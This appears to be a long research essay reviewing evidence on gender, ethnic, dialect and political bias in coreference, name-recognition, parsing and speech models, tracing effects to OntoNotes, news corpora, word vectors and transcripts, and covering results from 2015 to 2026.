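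The third and fourth rows show the effects of the corpus and the vectors separately. The gap was 7.9 with the new vectors, which left the imbalance in OntoNotes in place, and 5.9 with the swapped copy, which left the one in the vectors. With both imbalances present, the gap was about 22, much more than the sum of the other two. The corpus and the vectors seem to have reinforced each other, so assigning OntoNotes a percentage of the bias makes little sense. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between training runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

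The changes barely improved the system's average score on Type 1 sentences, which went from 62.7 to 63.4. Its score rose by 13 points on anti-stereotypical sentences but fell by 12 on pro-stereotypical ones. The original system had been getting many of the pro-stereotypical sentences right because the correct answer happened to match the stereotype.

On the test half of WinoBias, which the team used only once, the Type 1 gap fell from 27.2 to 2.1 and the Type 2 gap from 11.3 to 0.4. The score on OntoNotes itself fell by only 0.7. But the average score on Type 2 sentences dropped from 82.9 to 78.2, so the gap there narrowed partly because the repaired system did worse on sentences it used to get right.

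### A second carrier in the same package

The rule-based system had the largest gap, 39.2 points, although it was not trained on OntoNotes or any other data. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes where such a system can get its stereotypes.

Many coreference systems of the time looked up a noun's likely gender in a list that Bergsma and Lin compiled in 2006. They had counted how often nouns occurred with male and female pronouns in 85 gigabytes of news from the web. In the list, 9.2% of mentions of "doctor" are female. The organisers of the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL contests distributed the list with their OntoNotes data, so teams that downloaded the package received a second source of gender stereotypes, which they could not have found by reading the OntoNotes documents.

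In the feature-based system, most of the measured bias came from this list rather than from the texts that the 2022 warning is about. After replacing the names, Zhao and colleagues found a Type 1 gap of 9.1. Balancing the male and female counts in the list reduced it to 0.2, while adding the gender-swapped copy of OntoNotes and leaving the list unchanged reduced it only to 7.7. The balanced list also helped more on Type 2 sentences, where the gap was 3.6, compared with 9.6 for the swapped corpus.

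Word vectors and gender lists are each absent from some later systems. Grenander and colleagues' system uses XLNet in place of the word vectors used in 2017.

### Does the gap appear in OntoNotes text?

WinoBias sentences are deliberately hard, so Zhao and colleagues also tested their systems on more ordinary text, the development part of OntoNotes. They replaced the names in these documents, then ran the systems on them with the original genders and with the genders reversed. The neural system scored 66.4 with the original genders and 65.9 with them reversed, while the feature-based system scored 61.3 and 60.3. They concluded that systems often ignore gender when the text offers enough other clues.

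The overall F1 score covers companies, places and events, as well as repeated names that a system can link just by matching the words. Webster and colleagues instead looked only at links between gendered pronouns and names in the OntoNotes test set. The same neural system scored 68.9 on masculine pronouns and 51.9 on feminine ones, a gap of 17 points.

Differences between the two tests could explain why one system lost half a point in one and showed a 17-point gap in the other. The reversed documents keep the same stories and change only the gender. Webster and colleagues compared passages about men with different passages about women, and the passages about women may have been harder. Their feminine pairs came from only 104 clusters, compared with 403 for the masculine ones, so a few long documents could have had a large effect. The reversed documents, however, contained codes in place of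 names, so that test could not detect whether a system handles women's names worse than men's.

Other results from Webster and colleagues suggest that training on OntoNotes does not always produce a 17-point gap. Two other neural systems had gaps of 0.4 and 3.9 points on the same pronouns, and the rule-based Stanford system did better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones, 53.2 to 47.7. On a separate set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, all four systems did better on the masculine ones, by 5 points for the Washington system and by up to 10 for the others. It seems safe to say that these systems were less accurate on text about women, by an amount that depends heavily on the system and the text.

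### Are the data or the models to blame?

Rudinger and colleagues built a similar test, Winogender, at about the same time as WinoBias. It has 720 sentences built from 120 templates, two for each of 60 occupations. In one template, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and "she" is the paramedic. Its partner ends with "even though she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Each sentence also has a version with "he" and one with "they". Changing only the gender marker and checking whether the answer changes is called *counterfactual substitution*.

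Changing "he" to "she" in the test sentences should not change whom the pronoun refers to. Paid online workers chose the intended answer 94.9% of the time, and the majority was right on 718 of the 720 sentences. The Stanford rule-based system gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68% of the pairs, compared with 28% for the Berkeley system and 13% for a neural system by Clark and Manning.

The systems' failures on this test were systematic rather than random. Rudinger and colleagues measured how strongly each system preferred to link female pronouns to each occupation, and correlated this with the share of women in that job. They used two measures of the share, official employment statistics and the Bergsma and Lin list. A correlation of 1 would mean the preferences followed the shares perfectly.

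| System | Correlation with employment | Correlation with news text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Feature-based | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Neural | 0.31 | 0.35 |

All three systems followed the news text more closely than the labour market, and the rule-based system followed the news very closely. Women were 38.5% of American managers, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in the list were female, and none of the three systems treated any manager as female. The writing and selection of news lowered the share from 38.5% to 5.18%, and the systems amplified that bias by lowering it to zero.

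Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, present the two 2018 papers as disagreeing, with Zhao and colleagues partly blaming the datasets and Rudinger and colleagues mainly blaming the models. This reading has some basis, since Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the systems "overgeneralize the attribute of gender" and so make mistakes that people do not. But they also trace the direction of those mistakes to text statistics, so the two papers disagree less than this reading implies.

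In the WinoBias experiments, the neural system's Type 1 gap fell from 26.6 to 1.1 with no change to the program itself, so what it learned from clearly mattered. But the feature-based system learned from the same OntoNotes documents and started with a gap of only 10.6, so a system's design and the other resources it uses must matter as well.

Emami and colleagues argue instead that coreference systems make little use of the situation a sentence describes and rely on surface cues, of which gender is only one. To test this, they collected 8,724 sentences in which gender cannot help, such as one where Paul helps Lionel hide "when he was pursued by the authorities". Systems of all three kinds did much worse than people. The WinoBias results also support this view. After all three changes, the neural system no longer relied on gender, but its average on Type 1 sentences was still only 63.4, and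 it was no better at inferring that a busy physician would hire a secretary.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Those systems are now mainly of historical interest, since people can ask a general-purpose language model what a pronoun refers to. Such a model has learned from vastly more text than OntoNotes contains, so its score on WinoBias is not evidence about OntoNotes in particular. But the models that researchers have put through these tests still show the problem, despite having more training data and a better grasp of context.

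In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran six models on both tests. They then repeated the tests after adding one worked example before each question. The reasoning in the example relied on the events in the sentence and made no assumptions about gender.

| Model | WinoBias gap | With example | Winogender gap | With example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 12.1 |
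| Llama 3 8B | 44.8 | 25.4 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.8 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2 Alpaca 7B | 7.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Qiu and colleagues call this measure an accuracy gap but do not define it. It is presumably the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on sentences that agree with the stereotype and accuracy on sentences that go against it. The 2018 gaps were differences in F1, so GPT-4o's gap of 40.4 does not mean that it is more biased than the Washington system was.

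The weakest model, Llama 2 Alpaca, has the smallest gaps. It scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. A model that picked people at random would have no gender gap, so Llama 2 Alpaca's gap of 7.8 probably reflects poor understanding rather than fairness.

The worked example helped every model, but other prompts could widen the gender gap. When Qiu and colleagues told GPT-4o that Susan had become a mechanical engineer "despite being a female", along with a similar statement about a male teacher, its WinoBias gap rose to 46.0 and its Winogender gap to 43.8. Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce bias either. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one model's reasoning relied on typical gender associations with mechanics and housekeepers. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues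 (2026) found no consistent improvement from such reasoning on four other tests.

A model that writes text has to choose pronouns as well as interpret them. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) blanked out the pronouns in WinoBias and asked small models to fill them in. The sentences come in male and female versions, so an unbiased model would choose male and female words about equally often. On Type 1 sentences, Llama 3.1 8B chose a male word 60.7% of the time and a female one 13.3%; the rest of its answers were unusable. The figures for Mistral 7B were 67.6% and 17.9%. For both models, roughly four out of five gendered answers were male.

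The problem extends beyond occupations. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used sentences about two people of the same gender, such as one where Matthew emails Joshua "because he wanted to ask a question". Gender doesn't show who the pronoun refers to in these sentences, and most of the people have names or family roles instead of jobs. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers, and a merely probable answer did not count as a definite one.

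| | Female names and pronouns | Male names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.3 | 47.9 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as people on the male sentences and 14 points worse on the female ones. This is *unequal accuracy* with no obvious stereotype about work, and it resembles what Webster and colleagues found for pronouns and names in OntoNotes.

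Accuracy alone can also miss differences in how confident a model is. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared the probabilities that six open models gave to pronouns with human judgments of which pronoun the stereotype favoured. The mismatch was larger for female pronouns in five of the six models on Winogender, but larger for male pronouns in four of the six on WinoBias. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) built a larger set of 31,756 examples and found that one model, Mistral-8B, was highly confident in its wrong answers, which a standard fairness measure did not detect.

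#### Old tests and new models

Both tests have been public since 2018, so newer models may have been trained on their sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises this concern about Winogender. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, found signs of it in WinoBias. When they added descriptions such as "young" or "White" to the people in the sentences, five models became less confident of the right answer, even when the description referred to a privileged group. They take this as evidence that the models relied more on memorisation than on reasoning. Unusual phrases such as "the White nurse" could also have lowered the models' confidence, whether or not they had memorised the sentences. If models have memorised the answers, a small gap on these tests is weak evidence of fairness, though a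 large gap is still worrying.

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) had models choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun in a revised set of Winogender sentences. Adding a sentence with another pronoun before the test sentence shifted the probabilities in every model, though it should have made no difference.

Newer models have been tested in a different way. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave ten models phrases that fit a stereotype of men or of women and recorded how often each model attributed a phrase to the opposite gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed feminine phrases to men at an average rate of 0.31, but masculine phrases to women at a rate of only 0.01. For Mistral Small 4, the rates were 0.16 and 0.39. Of the ten models, three attributed feminine phrases to men significantly more often than masculine phrases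 to women, and two did the reverse, though the result for one of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disappeared when the researchers left out three control phrases.

The other five showed no significant difference. They include GPT-5.5, with rates of 0.10 and 0.09, and Claude Fable 5, with 0.12 for both. These low rates mean that both models rarely went against the stereotype for either gender, so the lack of a significant difference does not make them neutral.

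## How well do such systems handle people the corpus rarely mentions?

A system learns little about the names, pronouns or way of writing of people who hardly appear in its training corpus. It may therefore make more mistakes with them, even if nothing in the corpus is hostile or stereotyped.

A name recogniser can correctly label a name that is missing from its training corpus by using the capital letter, the spelling, the surrounding words, and whatever its encoder or word vectors retained from other text. Counting who is missing from OntoNotes therefore suggests where to look for errors, but researchers have to test a system to find out whether it makes them.

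### Women's names and place names

In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues took the first names in the US register of baby names from 1880 to 2018 and put them into nine templates. One template was the name alone, and the others were short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person" or "Charlotte is eating food". A recogniser should label the name as a person every time. The team tested the small, medium and large English models of spaCy 2.1, a widely used language-processing library, and two other tools, CoreNLP 3.9 and Flair.

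In the "is a person" sentences, all five models missed a larger share of girls than of boys when each name was weighted by the number of babies who received it. Counting every name once gave the same result, with four marginal exceptions. The other templates mostly followed the same pattern.

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest the training text as a possible cause. Of the register's names that occur in the training part of OntoNotes, 2,758 are female and 3,832 are male, so 42% are female, compared with 62% in the full register. This comparison overstates the shortage of women in the corpus, because many of the register's female names are so rare that few of them would appear in a corpus this size even if half the people in it were women. But a female share below 50% is hard to explain without some shortage.

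The models may also miss some names because those names have other meanings. The five most common girls' names of 2018 that Flair got wrong were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora. All five are also names of cities, and Flair labelled them as locations. The boys' names it got wrong include Jordan, Christian and King, which also have other meanings. The five most common boys' names it got wrong belonged to 20,930 babies, compared with 39,471 for the five girls' names.

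"Charlotte" may well have appeared many times in a recogniser's news training text as the name of a city. If so, the recogniser is reproducing how often the word refers to a city, and more articles about women called Susan would not help. Separating the two causes would require comparing male and female names that are equally common and equally likely to be places, which Mehrabi and colleagues did not do. These errors may also have little to do with OntoNotes. Flair's labels "location" and "miscellaneous" are those of CoNLL-2003, an older corpus of Reuters news, so the version they tested was probably trained on that corpus.

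### Names from eight groups

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, compared 123 first names typical of eight groups, though names are an imperfect stand-in for groups. They put every combination of three names into sentences adapted from Winogender, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", which produced 217 million sentences. They also included a name unfamiliar to every system, using "Syedtiastephen" for the ready-made tools and a generic unknown-word marker for the models they trained themselves.

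For four of the six models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model recognised the name as a person. The two spaCy 2.1.0 models were trained on OntoNotes. The other two learned to label names from CoNLL-2003, one using GloVe word vectors and the other using ELMo, an encoder that builds word representations from letters. The last column gives the number of times each group's names occur in the CoNLL-2003 training text.

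| Names | spaCy small | spaCy large | GloVe | ELMo | Occurrences in CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| Black men | 35 | 78 | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Hispanic women | 37 | 84 | 87 | 83 | 22 |
| Hispanic men | 46 | 82 | 79 | 86 | 89 |
| Muslim women | 43 | 83 | 91 | 81 | 8 |
| Muslim men | 50 | 83 | 94 | 93 | 68 |
| White women | 56 | 96 | 97 | 91 | 17 |
| White men | 77 | 93 | 97 | 91 | 148 |
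| Unknown name | 8 | 30 | 76 | 93 | – |

The small spaCy model has a gap of 47 points between its recognition of Black women's names and White men's names. In the large model, the widest gap is 17 points, between Black men's and White women's names. Both models learned from OntoNotes, so the corpus alone cannot explain the size of the gap. The large model was less reliable on real news sentences, where it recognised 57% of Muslim women's names and 79% of White women's.

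The CoNLL-2003 counts show that errors cannot be inferred just from a name's absence from the training text. None of the Black women's names occurs there, yet the GloVe model recognised them 89% of the time. The same model did worst on Hispanic men's names, although they occur more often than those of any group except White men. One of those names is Santiago, which is also a city.

The choice of encoder or word vectors greatly affected the results. With the same labelled corpus, the ELMo model scored between 81% and 93% across the eight groups, while a model with ConceptNet vectors scored between 70% and 96%. The makers of the ConceptNet vectors had tried to remove gender and ethnic bias from them. The ELMo model was also the only one of the six that did not do best on White names. But each group has only 15 or 16 names, so a single awkward one like Santiago can move a group's score by up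 to 7 points.

### News from the rest of the world

For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,075 English-language news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. Every model they trained on OntoNotes or CoNLL-2003 did markedly worse on these articles, some by more than 10 F1 points.

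One model trained on CoNLL-2003, with the encoder RoBERTa, scored 92.5 on that corpus, 83.3 on the worldwide articles and 76.1 on the Indigenous ones. When the researchers retrained it on both CoNLL-2003 and the worldwide articles, its score on the worldwide articles rose to 90.1, while its score on CoNLL-2003 fell by only half a point, to 92.0. They found much the same when they combined the new articles with OntoNotes, which suggests that such a gap is fairly easy to repair once someone has labelled the missing text.

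Some of the errors do seem to come from unfamiliarity. A CoNLL-trained model labelled Garma, an Indigenous Australian festival, as a place in a sentence about the prime minister's "attendance at Garma", but got it right when the researchers replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving". The model also split the name of the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol into pieces. But part of the drop comes from labelling habits. The CoNLL-2003 annotators marked "US$" as a name and left the yen and the zloty unmarked, so a model that left the rupee unmarked was following its training.

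### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

Some people use "they" as their personal pronoun, and others use newer ones such as "xey" or "ze". In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé III (2021) searched thirteen English coreference datasets, including OntoNotes, for three sets of newer pronouns and found only one "hir", almost certainly a typo for "his".

Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, sampled 100 OntoNotes sentences containing "they" or "them" and found none in which the pronoun referred to one specific person. A sample of 100 could easily miss something that occurs in 1% or 2% of cases, but the true figure is probably close to zero, because OntoNotes was last released in 2013 and, according to Cao and Daumé III, the *Washington Post* didn't accept this use until late 2015, and the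 Associated Press until 2017.

To test the effect, Baumler and Rudinger adapted Winogender and three similar tests into 4,077 templates. In "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead", "they" refers to Riley, while in the partner sentence it refers to the paramedics. Another version replaces Riley with "someone". Three of the five systems tested were trained only on OntoNotes. The other two, BERT and SpanBERT, were pretrained encoders fine-tuned on OntoNotes, like Grenander and colleagues' system. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

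| System | "They" is a named person | "They" is "someone" | "They" is the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning | 1.0 | 1.1 | 95.6 |
| Hugging Face | 1.3 | 2.0 | 98.8 |
| End-to-End | 0.8 | 41.6 | 98.4 |
| SpanBERT | 6.7 | 49.0 | 92.4 |
| BERT | 14.5 | 61.8 | 84.6 |

Baumler and Rudinger suggest that BERT did better with named people because its pretraining text, which included Wikipedia, contained this use of "they". I expect such text to help, but the scores are weak evidence that it did.

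BERT also got 15.4% of the group sentences wrong. A system that ignored the meaning and picked the named person 15% of the time would score 15% and 85%, almost exactly BERT's scores. The other four pairs of scores also add up to about 100 or less, so there is little sign that any of the five systems could tell the two readings apart.

On the "someone" sentences, however, the End-to-End system resolved 41.6% and the Clark and Manning system 1.1%, although both had learned from the same OntoNotes text. A system's design can evidently greatly affect how much it learns from a corpus with few relevant examples.

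Coreference systems did even worse on newer pronouns. Cao and Daumé III collected 95 documents, mostly by or about trans and non-binary people, and checked whether five systems marked each pronoun as a mention, before any linking. The systems found at least 95% of "he" and "she" and 85% to 97% of "they", but at most 25% of the newer pronouns. Two Stanford systems found none of these. One of the two is rule-based, so new examples in OntoNotes would not help it, and somebody would presumably have to add the pronouns to its rules.

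General-purpose language models now handle singular "they" much better. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Hartmann avoided OntoNotes because it lacks the newer uses of "they". The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators with a language background. The model was still significantly less accurate when "they" meant one specific person than when it meant a group. The models only had to choose a category, so these scores are not comparable with those of Baumler and Rudinger, whose systems had to find the right person.

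Newer pronouns remain difficult in at least one other language. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, on German. The models almost never chose the newer pronouns "xier" and "en" unless an earlier sentence had used them. When one had, the models could repeat the pronoun, but accuracy fell for every pronoun, old or new, once the text also mentioned a second person. Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models barely beat chance on the English version of that task.

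### Who wrote the text

A corpus can also lack certain writers. Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, suspected that tools trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, whose average reader was 55, would work better for older people. They used the Penn Treebank's Journal articles, which OntoNotes also draws on, to train two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then ran both on British customer reviews.

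Average accuracy was 88.3% for writers over 45 and 88.1% for writers under 35. Before rounding, the difference was 0.25 points, or one extra error in 400 words. For German the gap was 1.5 points, but those programs had learned from a German newspaper. The younger reviewers used more constructions built around verbs, while the older reviewers, like the Journal, used more built around nouns. The younger reviewers did not use more unfamiliar words. The age effect may be real, but for English it is too small to matter in most uses.

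The evidence on the gender of writers is weaker. Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019), in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, identified the 96 women and 283 men who wrote 886 Journal articles, and trained grammar tools on text by women, by men, or by both. They reported that the tools analysed men's sentences best after training on men's text alone, and women's sentences best after training on a mixture. They concluded that men had "lucked out" because the Journal has so many male authors.

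Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, reran the parsing experiments six times with different random starting points and could not reproduce this pattern. Women's sentences were the easiest for every model. They traced a likely cause of the earlier result to the balancing step, which was meant to make the two sets comparable. Men's sentences were on average 0.24 words shorter than women's in the original articles but 3.19 words longer after balancing, and longer sentences are harder to parse. These experiments therefore no longer support the claim that parsers trained on Journal text work worse on women's writing.

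Dialect makes a much larger difference. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) compared two parsers on 100 tweets in language associated with African American users and 100 in language associated with white users. The person who labelled the correct links did not know which group each tweet came from. SyntaxNet found 64.0% of the grammatical links in the first group and 80.4% in the second, and CoreNLP found 50.0% and 71.0%. Both groups of tweets are informal, so informality alone cannot explain gaps of 16 and 21 points.

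Language filters may exclude some of these writers' text before any parser runs. A popular language identifier classed 13.2% of the African American tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white ones. The researchers read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own identifier had rejected, and only 3 were clearly in another language. They largely fixed the problem by adding a model that recognised the dialect. However, they did not retrain the parsers on other text, so the parsing gap cannot be attributed to OntoNotes or the Journal.

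### What the tools learn from now

The name tests covered software from 2018 and 2019, and an update can make the results worse. Mehrabi and colleagues found that spaCy's medium model missed more names after the update from version 2.0 to 2.1, and the increase was about twice as large for female names. The 2026 pronoun studies tested general language models, so they don't show how a current spaCy release treats names. Anyone who relies on a current release would need to run the name tests again.

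OntoNotes is still in use. Explosion, the company that develops spaCy, lists OntoNotes 5 as a commercially licensed source for its small Chinese model. The English models in spaCy 2.1 were trained on OntoNotes, and given the licence, the current ones probably are too. *Stanza* (2020), which describes Stanford's language-processing toolkit, used OntoNotes to benchmark English name recognition and acknowledged that most of the toolkit's models were each trained on a single dataset. Shan and colleagues have since added a Stanza model trained on both OntoNotes and their worldwide articles.

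*ScispaCy* (2019), a version of spaCy for biomedical text, added only the grammar labels from OntoNotes to the training of its tagger and parser, so that they would handle general English better. A shortage of women's names in the corpus's name labels therefore could not affect its name recogniser by that route, but its parser could still inherit a weakness on unfamiliar dialects.

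## What have news, transcripts and religious texts passed on to other models?

No published experiment seems to isolate what a model learned from the Wall Street Journal articles, telephone calls or Bible verses in OntoNotes, but researchers have studied what other models learn from similar sources. Some of those models generate text, so they can repeat a source's wording as well as pick up its associations.

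### News

The evidence that Grenander and colleagues cite for their warning is about news. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a widely used set of word vectors computed from Google News articles. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, and subtracting one vector from another can capture a relationship, as in

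$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{king}} - \overrightarrow{\text{queen}}$$

The same arithmetic produced the pair in the paper's title, with "computer programmer" in place of "king" and "homemaker" in place of "queen".

To find out how common such pairs were, the team had a program search for words that were close in meaning and differed in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each of the best 150 pairs. At least half of the workers called 29 of these learned associations stereotyped, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and at least half called 72 appropriate, such as queen–king.

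The vector for "nurse" was closer to the female words, because the vectors draw on all the contexts in which a word appears. Counting phrases in the articles could have given the opposite impression, since "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". This is presumably because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected.

Gender also affected words that have nothing to do with it. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues split each vector *w* into a part along the gender direction *g* and a remainder:

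$$w = (w\cdot g)\,g + w_\perp$$

Removing the gender component from the word vectors eliminated 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Removing it from words that should be neutral is also the core of the paper's debiasing method, which Zhao and colleagues later used in their WinoBias experiments.

This is good evidence that a model can learn stereotypes from edited news, but the stereotypes were not specific to news. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from most female to most male, and the ranking from the news vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from vectors trained on a general web crawl. Replacing the news with other text would probably have changed little. The paper's example of harm, a search engine that ranks John's student web page above Mary's, is hypothetical.

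#### Political leaning

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of news more directly. The researchers gave separate copies of two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further pretraining on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They first filtered out text that looked hateful, to avoid creating hateful models, so the experiment tested whether text that was not openly hateful could still do harm.

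They placed each copy on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they had it complete the sentence "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most shifts were small. News changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points on average and its economic score by 0.90. Left-leaning Reddit text had a much larger effect, moving the social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer or on more text did not push the model towards the extremes.

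When a source's outlook shows up in a model's answers, that is a form of source style. To test whether this affected how the models performed in use, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four of the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The four differed only in their extra pretraining text. The table shows how well each copy detected hate speech against ten groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
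|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

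With news, the left-leaning copy did better on the first seven groups and the right-leaning copy on the other three. The differences are small, between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and some could be chance. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning models tend to be better at spotting hatred of dominant groups. The Reddit results fit this less well than the news results, because the left-leaning copy did 2.5 points better on hatred of men.

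An overall score would barely show this unequal accuracy. On one version of the hate-speech data, the two news copies scored 88.8% and 88.5% overall.

The left-leaning and right-leaning copies also differed in how they judged false claims. Each group was stricter with outlets from the other side. Both left-leaning copies accepted a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, which the right-leaning copies identified as false. The right-leaning copies accepted a false statement by Donald Trump about record crime, which the left-leaning copies identified as false.

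Feng and colleagues varied only the text, so their results are better evidence of cause than the word vectors. But they trained each copy on a whole corpus with one political leaning, whereas the news in OntoNotes is a mixture. The Grenander system is also trained on that news only during fine-tuning, using labels for the correct links between words. I expect a weaker political effect there, if any.

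#### State media and old newswire

Xinhua and Voice of America both supplied text for OntoNotes, and sorting outlets into American left and right does not capture their outlook. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all extracted from FineWeb, a large modern training corpus of web text. In some languages with little text online, state media makes up a substantial share of all web data, as much as 17.8% for Uyghur.

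The paper also tested systems that look up articles before answering a question. When these systems drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers differed more between languages. Because the systems used the articles while answering, this result does not show what a model learns from state media in training.

There is less evidence about older news. In *Newswire*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 2.7 million American wire articles from 1878 to 1977 by finding stories that many local papers had printed. They recommend the collection for training language models, but warn that some of it may be inaccurate or offensive. They chose not to remove toxic content because filtering would make the collection useless for studying the period.

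Like Grenander and colleagues, they based their warning on the nature of the texts and did not test it on a model. They report that only 4.6% of the mentions of people they could match to Wikipedia refer to women. The matching may exaggerate the imbalance, since it leaves out women without a Wikipedia article. Still, a model trained on this collection would have few examples of women in public life to learn from.

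### Transcripts

The best evidence on transcripts comes from speech recognition. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-to-text model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings and accompanying text. Whisper is usually accurate, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The clips came from AphasiaBank, part of the same TalkBank archive that holds the CallHome calls. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The team checked by hand the clips where the two runs gave clearly different text and at least one was longer than what the person had said. They confirmed invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total.

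The researchers judged 38% of the Whisper transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Of all the transcripts with invented text, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained language that gave a false impression of authority, such as thanking viewers or sending them to a website. Some transcripts fall into more than one category. In one clip, someone retelling a story said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people".

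Whisper invented text for 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. The difference was slightly larger, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education. Aphasia can be a disability, so the higher error rate affects a protected group.

Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses cause the invented text. On average, 41% of each aphasia clip contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% of each control clip, and in their statistical model, clips with a larger silent share were more likely to contain invented text. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because within each group the clips with invented text were only slightly more silent than the rest (42.4% versus 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% versus 15.4% for the controls).

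Whisper improved during the study. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Five other companies' systems produced none on the same clips. However, this comparison favors the other systems, because the researchers chose clips on which Whisper had failed and did not search for clips on which the others fail.

#### Did the text come from video captions?

A Whisper transcript of a retelling of Cinderella ends with "Thank you for watching", and Koenecke and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data explains such phrases. They point to news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. These reports are weak evidence that Whisper itself learned from YouTube, because they describe its output rather than its training data.

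In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal noises and traffic. It produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" together accounted for 35% of these outputs, and "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" appeared about 560 times.

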